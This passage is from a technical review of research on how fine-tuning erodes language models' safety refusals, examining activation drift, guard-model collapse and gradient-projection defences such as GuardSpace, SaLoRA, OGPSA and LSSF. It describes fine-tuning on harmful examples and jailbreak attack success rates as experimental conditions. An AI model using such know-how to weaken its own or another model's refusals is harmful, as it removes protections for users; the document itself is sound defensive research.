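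This pattern looks more like an overlap present from the start than like the curvature mechanism of Springer and colleagues, in which the drift begins at zero. The later rise does not require curvature either. Suppose every update has the same systematic effect plus independent noise from its batch of examples. The noise partly cancels over many steps, so the cosine rises. If we choose the amount of noise to fit the first two measurements, this simple model predicts 0.67 at step 100, close to what Poppi and Lukas found. (Overlap in activations from the first step does not rule out near-orthogonality in weight space, as the matrix example shows.)

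Blocking movement along the reversion direction during training reduced harmfulness from 19.0% ± 4.0% to 8.5% ± 1.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. If the ± figures are standard errors, the difference is about 2.5 times its own standard error, which is reasonable evidence that the direction affects harmfulness.

Blocking also changed the final cosine from 0.648 to −0.211. Removing only the part of the drift along the reversion direction would have given zero, so the model moved somewhat away from its earlier behaviour. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from a push in the opposite direction rather than from preventing reversion. Blocking a different direction with equal strength would help separate these two explanations.

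Poppi and Lukas call the safety direction they found a "causally relevant mediator" of early reversion in their setup, which seems about right. They do not claim it is the only one.

The share of the rise in harmfulness that blocking prevented depends on how harmful the model was before fine-tuning, since a rate of 8.5% remained with blocking. If the starting rate was zero, blocking prevented 55% of the rise. If it was 5%, blocking prevented 75%, and if it was 8.5%, blocking prevented all of it. If the model started below 8.5%, something other than average drift along this direction must have weakened refusals, because the blocked model's drift pointed the other way. Fine-tuning could have shifted activations along other refusal directions, or made later layers respond differently to the same activations.

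*Representational Inertia* (2026) found that the later layers of fine-tuned models can still process activations from the model before fine-tuning, and that inserting those activations often restores the old behaviour. Like the last-layer patching in the previous section, this does not show which weights caused the change.

### Is a random direction a fair comparison?

Poppi and Lukas compared the drift with random directions in activation space. In all 24 combinations of training run and step, the cosine was above the 99th percentile for random directions. The 24 results are not independent, since several steps come from the same run.

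The larger problem is that real activations do not spread evenly over all their dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that a layer's contributions in a Llama model cluster in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. If drift and reversion both follow the directions in which activations usually vary, they will often point in similar directions for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows how high the cosine between two random directions can be when both lie in a smaller space.

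| Dimensions available | 99th percentile of the cosine |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.75 |

Cosines of 0.43 and 0.65 are far above chance in 500 dimensions, so the clustering found in Llama would not explain them by itself. Neither would stand out in eight dimensions. Eight dimensions is an extreme case, but *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing changes to activations, uses random directions from the eight strongest activation dimensions as one of its comparisons. It describes a fully random direction as one that "preserves nothing but scale".

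An alternative is to draw random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations, but this can also fail. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models, a few activation entries are so large that nearly all such directions line up with them. The comparison then has no power to detect anything. The paper's main remedy is to rescale every entry by its usual spread before comparing.

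A more direct control would add random weight changes of the same size as the real update and measure how the activations drift. This drift would be subject to the same preferred directions, because the random changes would pass through the same network. If the activations still drifted toward earlier behaviour, reversion would be a general effect of disturbing the weights. The blocking experiment is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this comparison.

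Other activation measurements have a similar problem. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosine similarities above 0.90 between activations for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. The above-chance overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found between activations for maths and harmful prompts may therefore be weak evidence about safety.

### Guard models that stop separating safe from unsafe

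In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues studied three guard models, which screen requests before another model sees them. They trained each with LoRA for three passes over 2,000 Alpaca examples. They then measured refusals on 20 harmful prompts by searching for keywords, and compared the last layer's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The separation score in the table is the distance between the two average activations divided by the spread within the groups.

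| Guard model | Refusals | Separation score | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of activations predicts safety better than how far they move. The table supports this only for Granite Guardian. WildGuard lost most of its refusals while its separation score rose slightly, and LlamaGuard-3 refused more often as its score fell. But LlamaGuard-3's increase was only two answers across 20 prompts. Counting keywords is also a poor way to measure refusal in these models, which are built to classify requests. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's answers counted as neither refusal nor compliance.

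WildGuard's result resembles the matrix example, in which harmful and harmless requests remain separated but the refusal is lost. Hossain and colleagues likewise attribute the result to a change in how the model uses that separation.

Granite Guardian's result is harder to interpret. Harmful and harmless prompts had the same average activation (a distance of zero), and the cosine with the original activations was also zero. All the model's answers were incoherent or off-topic. These results look more like a broken model or a calculation error than a specific loss of refusals.

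Hossain and colleagues also report that 77% of Granite Guardian's activation change lay in its safety subspace. This is a ratio of lengths, so the share of squared length is about 59%. But they built the 32-dimensional subspace from the main variation among 38 different harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, which can vary in at most 57 dimensions after centring. The subspace therefore includes much of the ordinary variation in activations, so a large share of drift there doesn't show that fine-tuning targets safety.

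Their remedy, Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR), penalises changes to activations in that subspace during training, weighting some directions more heavily than others. Hossain and colleagues call the weights Fisher information, but their formula averages squared activations and involves no gradients. The penalty also increases when the task and safety gradients conflict.

With FW-SSR, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts, although movement within the subspace fell by only 37%. On a broader set of tests, WildGuard's attack success rate was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after plain fine-tuning and 3.6% with FW-SSR. These tests are better evidence that the penalty helps, because they don't rely on only 20 prompts. The evidence that the penalty restores the original arrangement is less consistent, because the paper's table for Granite Guardian shows the distance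 between averages returning to 93% of its original value, while a plot of the same layer implies 14%.

### From weight changes to probabilities

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that studies of gradient geometry do not explain how a weight change alters the probability of an aligned answer. They derive that link. At a given point in an answer, let p be the probability that the finished answer will be aligned. To first order,

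change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × (a − u) · Δz

Here z is the list of scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token, and Δz is the change in those scores. The vectors a and u give the next-token probabilities among aligned and unaligned answers. The full formula adds these changes over all positions in the answer, giving more weight to positions the model is more likely to reach.

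Suppose every refusal starts with "Sorry" and every harmful answer with "Sure". The chance of refusal then depends only on the gap between the model's scores (logits) for those two words. If fine-tuning narrows the gap by 2, a 99% refusal rate falls to 93%, but an 80% rate falls to 35%. The same change in scores can therefore have very different effects, so an update's overlap with safety directions is not enough to predict how many refusals will remain.

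The factor a − u also shows which direction the update should avoid, namely the one that changes the scores of refusals relative to harmful answers. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that similarity to harmful answers became a better guide once they subtracted similarity to refusals.

Huang and colleagues connect the scores to the weights using the neural tangent kernel between training examples and test requests. They assume that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, which is a version of the fixed-directions premise.

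They split the effect of each training step into a "driving force", which depends on the training data, and a "rebound force", which depends on the model's current predictions. In their account, the rebound force pulls an aligned model back toward its earlier state, more strongly when the model's aligned answers are alike. To test this, they trained base models to give safe answers of varying diversity, then trained those models on Alpaca. Models with less varied safe answers lost safety faster, even when they started out equally safe.

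The result is useful but does not isolate the rebound. Huang and colleagues reason that data unrelated to safety produce little driving force. But in their formula, both forces depend on the same kernel, and their combined effect also depends on the difference between the training text and what the model already predicts for it. If the kernel is close to zero, both the rebound and the driving force are too. On a harmless training prompt, the model also already predicts a helpful answer rather than a refusal, so the rebound need not weaken refusals.

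Huang and colleagues had also trained these models on Alpaca before the safety training, so that they could follow instructions. The later Alpaca stage therefore reused data from an earlier stage, which could speed up the reversal. They found a strong effect of this kind in another experiment, in which they trained models on safe answers, reversed the effect with unsafe ones, and then went back to the safe answers. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models became safe again, even though they started the last stage with about the same safety rate. A dataset that the models had never seen would be a better test of whether unrelated training pulls them back.

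## Training methods that keep updates away from safety directions

Several training methods force updates to be orthogonal to directions that matter for refusals. Researchers can also use these methods as experiments by comparing refusals with and without the constraint. If ordinary updates were already nearly orthogonal to those directions, removing the remaining overlap would make no difference. If removing it preserves refusals that ordinary training would weaken, that supports the claim that orthogonal updates do little harm, but counts against the claim that ordinary updates are orthogonal. Both conclusions depend on ruling out simpler explanations, such as a smaller update or extra safety training.

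### Task gradients that oppose safety gradients

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, that task gradients spread over many more dimensions, and that the two are often negatively correlated, so a step that lowers the task loss tends to raise the safety loss. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the conflicting part of each task gradient. For a task gradient g and a single safety direction s of length 1, a rule of this kind is

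g′ = g − (g · s)s, whenever g · s is negative

SPF reportedly recovers nearly all of the original model's safety and maintains performance on the new task, even when the training data are harmful or the fine-tuning is deep.

A negative correlation contradicts the randomness premise only if it is larger than chance would produce. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative inner products between task and safety gradients in "a large fraction" of training steps, but this could be true even of random gradients, whose inner product is negative half the time. The size of the cosine is more informative. With 8 billion weights, two random vectors have a cosine of about 10⁻⁵ in magnitude, so a consistent cosine of −0.04 (the size that He and colleagues found between ordinary and harmful examples) would be thousands of times larger than chance would produce.

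Removing such a component would shorten the gradient by less than 0.1%, and even removing one with a cosine of −0.3 would shorten it by only 5%. If SPF removes so little and still preserves refusals, it can't be working by keeping the update small. The larger the subspace a method removes, the harder it is to rule out that explanation and tell whether the choice of subspace mattered.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also report that one example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. This result is consistent with the concentrated refusal curvature that Guo and colleagues measured, and it suggests that refusals of different requests have similar gradients.

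Two other methods combine projection with safety training, so their success cannot be credited to orthogonality alone. *SafeGrad* (2025) found that defences that train on a task loss and a safety loss together become much less effective as the share of harmful data rises. It attributes this to conflicting gradients and removes the conflict, but it also adds a loss that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an aligned model. *NeuronGuard* also trains on a safety loss, and when the two gradients conflict it picks at random which one to correct, so in some steps it corrects the safety gradient and leaves the harmful part of the task gradient in place.

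### Updates that vanish on harmful prompts

GuardSpace, a method by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, uses activations to decide which updates to allow. They run harmful prompts through the aligned model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. Let W be the layer's weights and D the update. If DX = 0, then

(W + D)X = WX + DX = WX

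and the layer's output on those prompts is unchanged. To guarantee this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues write the update as D = BAP, where B and A are the two thin matrices of LoRA and P is the projection onto the directions orthogonal to every column of X. Since PX = 0, the update vanishes on X whatever values B and A take. They compute P once, before training.

If every trained layer has an exact projection and all other weights stay frozen, the guarantee extends to the whole network. The first layer's inputs come from the text itself, so they don't change, and neither do its outputs on the recorded prompts. The second layer then receives the same inputs as before, and so on up to the last. The model therefore processes these prompts exactly as it did before fine-tuning, and its probabilities for the first word of the answer are the same. The guarantee doesn't cover later words, because the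 words of the answer produce new activations that X does not contain.

This condition is much stronger than orthogonality between weight changes. A layer's gradient for an input x has the form δxᵀ, so its inner product with the update D is δᵀDx, which is zero for any error signal δ. The update is therefore orthogonal to every gradient those prompts could produce in that layer. The condition also doesn't rely on a small-step approximation, so the curvature argument against fixed projections does not apply to the recorded prompts.

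The two-input example from the previous section shows the difference. There, the update D = [[0, −1], [0, 0]] cancelled the refusal signal of the harmful request x = (1, 1). Projecting D so that it vanishes on x gives

DP = [[0.5, −0.5], [0, 0]]

The refusal signal for the harmful request now stays at 1. The update still changes the output for the harmless request (0, 1), but half as much as before.

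A prompt outside X is only partly protected. Its activation has one part in the span of X and one part orthogonal to it, and the update acts only on the orthogonal part. Suppose a new harmful request has the activation (0.6, 1), so its refusal signal is 0.6. The projected update lowers that signal to 0.4. If the model refuses when the signal is above 0.5, it now answers this request but still refuses the one in X.

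Projection methods may do the least to protect refusals of disguised harmful requests. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied models trained on synthetic data and found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, produce activations closer to those of safe requests. A projection built from plain harmful prompts may therefore miss most of what distinguishes jailbreaks.

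Changes in earlier layers can also break the guarantee. If they shift a layer's input from x to x + e, its output becomes Wx + (W + D)e instead of Wx. The original weights pass the error on, and the update can add to it. This matters if an earlier layer has no projection or only an approximate one.

SaLoRA, which Li, Si and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, restricts the output side instead. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues, it projects the features that the update adds into a subspace orthogonal to the original safety features. In the example, the harmful request's original output is (1, 0), so the update could not change the first output for any prompt, which would protect the new request (0.6, 1) as well. But SaLoRA would still allow an update that changed only the second output, and that change might make the model comply through its effect on a later layer. GuardSpace would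 block changes to either output, but only for certain prompts.

### GuardSpace with and without its projection

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 school mathematics problems, replacing a varying share with harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of answers to unseen harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe. Before fine-tuning, this percentage was 2.4%.

| Harmful share of training data | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
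|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 20.8% | 2.4% |

GuardSpace also starts training from the weight components that matter least on harmful prompts, but most of the benefit comes from the projection. When 10% of the training data was harmful, removing the projection raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 52.0%. Removing the starting point raised it only to 5.2%, or about four more unsafe answers if the test used 250 requests.

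The top row is the most relevant to benign fine-tuning. Unsafe answers fell from 8.8% to 2.8%, a drop of about three times its standard error. But AsFT did equally well, and it may work mainly by limiting the size of the update, so the clean-data results do not show that the null-space constraint has any special advantage.

The larger effects in the other rows involve harmful training examples. Their prompts probably resemble those in X, so the projection keeps the update from acting on them. In effect, it may filter the harmful examples out of the data. That is useful, but it is weak evidence about whether a mathematics update overlaps with safety directions.

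A smaller update is a less likely explanation here than for AsFT, because the model still learned the task. With 10% harmful data, its accuracy on mathematics was 28.0% with the projection and 28.6% without it. However, if X contains 1,000 independent activation vectors, the projection removes 1,000 of the 4,096 input directions of an attention matrix, which hold about a quarter of a random update's squared length.

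It is also unclear how the model can learn under the method as stated. Zhang, Yang and colleagues say they keep only directions in which the activations have exactly zero variation. They record activations at every position in 520 prompts, so an average of eight positions per prompt gives more vectors than the input space's 4,096 dimensions. Unless many of these vectors are linearly dependent, they span the whole space, so P is zero and the model can't learn anything. Yet its mathematics accuracy rose from 13.8% to 28.0%. The code probably treats small variation as zero, in which case DX is small but not zero.

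The unsafe share was 24.8% with 120 prompts and fell to between 4% and 6% with more than 220. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that a few hundred prompts are enough to capture harmful patterns. But more prompts also block more input directions of every kind, which could also explain the drop. They don't report testing a projection built from harmless prompts or from an equal number of random directions, either of which would help distinguish the two explanations. They did try several collections of harmful prompts, and all of them worked better than AsFT.

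Their longest test ran for eight passes through the data, or 1,000 steps if it used the batch size they report for the comparison methods. With the projection, the attack success rate stayed near its starting level throughout, but it exceeded 20% after six or seven passes without it. This is good evidence that a fixed projection can remain effective as training continues, at least for a small dataset.

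### Protecting the refusal subspace in activations

*RefusalGuard* applies a softer constraint. It freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to the activations. It finds a refusal subspace in the aligned model, holds that subspace fixed, and penalizes only the part of each edit that lies in it.

Asif and Amiri tested their method, RefusalGuard, on models trained on ten harmful examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate on AdvBench requests was 70.5% after LoRA and 0.85% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on school mathematics was also lower with RefusalGuard, at 67% compared with 76% after LoRA.

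By a second measure in the same table, RefusalGuard prevented much of the damage but far from all of it. The share of answers rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness was 67% after LoRA and 21% with RefusalGuard. The 21% figure is hard to reconcile with a 99% refusal rate, though some answers might begin with a refusal and then help anyway.

The comparison with LoRA also changes two things at once, because RefusalGuard edits activations instead of weights and adds a penalty. A fairer control uses the same activation edits without the penalty. Asif and Amiri include this control in their analysis of how refusals degrade, and the unpenalised edits also weakened refusals rapidly. This suggests that the protection comes from the penalty rather than the type of edit.

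They also found that the share of the change in activations lying within the refusal subspace rose sharply during training on the ten harmful examples, and they conclude that the updates "are not orthogonal to safety-relevant directions". One would expect this from training on harmful answers, so the result does not settle whether updates from benign data are orthogonal to those directions.

### A retest on ordinary tasks

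In an independent comparison, *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much weaker protection. They trained four models on ordinary tasks and tested several existing defences alongside their own. The table shows attack success rates on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, for the two models for which they also report results from plain fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 24.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

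| Model | Task | Plain | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Dialogue summaries | 34.5% | 28.0% | 33.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama | News topics | 39.0% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama | School maths | 29.0% | 26.5% | 28.0% | 24.5% |
| Llama | Science questions | 31.5% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 | Dialogue summaries | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 | News topics | 29.5% | 26.0% | 26.5% | 28.0% |
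| Qwen3 | School maths | 30.0% | 27.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 | Science questions | 33.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 28.5% |

On average, plain fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for SaLoRA, 4.1 for GuardSpace and 3.8 for Safe LoRA. The constraints prevented between a quarter and a half of the increase. The individual rates behind these averages are weak evidence because they appear to be fractions of 200 answers, which would give each a standard error of about 3 points.

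Despite the constraints, these models mostly learned their new tasks as well as with plain fine-tuning. Safe LoRA has no null-space guarantee and may work by erasing updates to selected matrices, yet it did as well as GuardSpace.

GuardSpace's weaker showing could have several causes. The test requests may differ from those used to build the projection, the projection may be only approximate, or the settings may have been unfavourable, as Qi, Wang and colleagues ran the baselines as competitors to their own method. Such methods are evidently difficult to reproduce, since Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried SaLoRA and left it out of their comparison after it did worse than all their other baselines. Testing the fine-tuned models on the prompts in X would help to distinguish these causes. If the models still refused those prompts but not others, the problem would be X's coverage.

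ASCENT reduced the attack success rate to between 2.5% and 11.5% in the eight settings above, well below the level before fine-tuning. Orthogonality alone would not be expected to do this, because at best it leaves refusals unchanged. ASCENT also makes the model safer by estimating the gradient of a safety score, with a second model as judge, and periodically moving the weights along the gradient's strongest components. Between these steps, it shrinks the parts of the task update that would lower the score and keeps the parts that would raise it.

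An ablation partly separates the two effects. Adding a safety step to plain fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate by 13.4 points on average. Also shrinking the harmful parts of the task update brought the total reduction to 20.2 points and restored task performance lost in the safety step. The additional 6.8-point reduction is evidence that the ordinary task updates contained parts that weakened refusals.

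### Whether the directions need recomputing

Qi, Wang and colleagues also measured how quickly the safety gradient changes direction during ordinary fine-tuning. They kept its strongest components in each weight matrix, re-estimated them after a number of training steps, and computed the cosine between the old and new versions. The cosine declined gradually, and 16 steps was the longest interval at which it stayed above 0.8 in all 16 combinations of model and task.

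A cosine of 0.8 means that 36% of the new gradient's squared length lies outside the old direction. Some of this may be noise from estimating the gradient, but noise alone would not explain a steady decline. The measurement is direct evidence against the premise that the directions stay fixed, even over a period much shorter than most fine-tuning runs.

Recomputing the directions more often was associated with better safety. When Qi, Wang and colleagues lengthened the interval between recomputations from 4 steps to 24, the average attack success rate after training on news topics rose from 3.9% to 9.0%. But a shorter interval also means more safety steps, so outdated directions may not have caused the difference.

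A cleaner test comes from a method that protects general abilities during safety training, rather than safety during later fine-tuning. Safety training can reduce a model's general abilities, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA) to prevent this. OGPSA computes one gradient on helpfulness data and one on truthfulness data, then subtracts from each safety gradient its component in the span of those two, much as Farajtabar and colleagues did to protect older tasks.

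They recompute both gradients every few steps. For the next table, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety data with direct preference optimization and varied only how often they recomputed the gradients. StrongREJECT measures safety on harmful requests (higher is safer), SimpleQA tests short factual questions, MMLU tests broad knowledge, and IFEval tests how precisely a model follows instructions.

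| Projection | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| None | 63.6 | 1.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| Never recomputed | 65.1 | 1.5 | 74.9 | 60.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.4 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.5 | 72.4 | 59.9 |

The fixed projection did not prevent any of the drop in SimpleQA score, but recomputing the projection every five steps prevented all of it. We would expect this if the relevant directions moved. The other tests show different patterns. MMLU was highest with the fixed projection, and IFEval was lowest when the projection was recomputed most often. The SimpleQA score also counts correct answers, so it may partly reflect how often the model declines to answer.

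The rise in StrongREJECT is unexpected, because removing part of the safety gradient should slow safety training or at best leave it unaffected. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the projection did lower this score, from 97.7 to 85.9. They do not explain why the two models differ.

GuardSpace and OGPSA seem to disagree about whether a fixed projection can work because they protect different things. OGPSA removes two gradient directions that are valid only near the weights where they were computed. GuardSpace blocks every change to a layer's response to the recorded activations, which covers those gradients and many others. A broad constraint can stay fixed because it doesn't depend on knowing exactly which directions matter. It also rules out many harmless updates, though the models in these experiments could still learn their tasks.

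*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) combines features of both by projecting the gradients of safety training onto a null space. It proves that the projected gradient never points against the original one, because the inner product of a gradient matrix A and its projection AP is the squared length of AP, which cannot be negative. The constraint can slow or stop training, but a small enough step along the projected gradient will not make the training objective worse.

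### Controls for size and choice of direction

Sun and colleagues also include the closest thing to an equal-size control, a baseline that moves the weights part of the way back to their original values after training. This shrinks the update without changing its direction. If OGPSA worked only by limiting how far the weights move, this baseline should do about as well. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

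| Training | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Safety training | 97.7 | 66.2 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| Safety training, update shrunk | 73.2 | 70.4 | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| Safety training with OGPSA | 85.9 | 71.6 | 63.8 | 3.1 |

The model with the projected update and the model with the shrunken update followed instructions almost equally well, but the projected one was considerably safer. The direction of the update therefore mattered as well as its size. Testing several degrees of shrinkage would make this conclusion firmer, because testing only one does not show the best trade-off between safety and instruction following that shrinking can achieve.

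Another ablation tests whether the choice of direction matters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing only the truthfulness gradient raised the SimpleQA score from 1.6 to 3.2, while removing only the helpfulness gradient raised it to 1.9. Each projection removed one direction, so the number of directions can't explain the difference. This comparison serves much the same purpose as a random-subspace control, though it is not quite one.

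These results are also strong evidence against the randomness premise. In a model with over 7 billion weights, two fixed directions would account for less than a billionth of a random gradient's squared length, so removing them would have no detectable effect. The safety gradients must have overlapped with the two general-ability gradients far more than chance predicts. Overlap is symmetric, so a first training step on that general data would also have had a component along the safety gradient.

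### Adding the safety part back

That overlap is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' claim that the safety subspace is stable and isolated from general ability. Their method, LSSF, repairs the model after training by adding a correction to the weights, rather than constraining the training itself.

To build the correction, Zhou and colleagues train the aligned model on 500 harmful examples and reverse the resulting update, which gives a "safety vector". They also run 128 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, through the aligned model and find the main directions of each layer's output. They project the safety vector onto these directions and add the result to the fine-tuned model. The directions come from the aligned model, so the researchers can reuse them for any fine-tuned version of it.

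The repair worked well. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned to sort news articles with LoRA, it refused 4% of AdvBench requests. LSSF raised this to 100%, while accuracy on the news task went from 86% to 85%. The 4% may exaggerate the damage, because a model trained to reply with a topic label might give one to a harmful request as well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that kind of behaviour in models trained on multiple-choice questions. (The unrepaired model's refusal rates on all three safety tests are also identical, to two decimal places, to those of a model trained on a different classification task. That could be a copying error.)

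RESTA, an earlier method, adds the whole safety vector without projecting it. On the same news task, it gave Llama an AdvBench refusal rate of only 51% and an accuracy of 69%, and the projected vector did better on both. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two methods were almost equal on both measures. The projection evidently removed something harmful from Llama's safety vector, but LSSF also rescales the directions it keeps, so the corrections may have differed in size.

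These results could occur without an isolated safety subspace. A correction can restore refusals while changing directions that ordinary tasks use, as long as the change is too small to do much harm to performance on those tasks. News classification is also an easy test of general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues ran a more demanding test by splitting updates into parts, and they found no subspace that affected only harmfulness.

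The stability claim may be easier to reconcile with the drift that Qi, Wang and colleagues measured. LSSF uses the main output directions on harmful requests, which could form a subspace large enough for the safety gradient to turn considerably without leaving it. To test both claims, Zhou and colleagues could repeat the repair with random output directions, matched for number and size, and measure a wide range of abilities. If the random directions restored refusals just as well, LSSF's success would be weak evidence of where safety lies.
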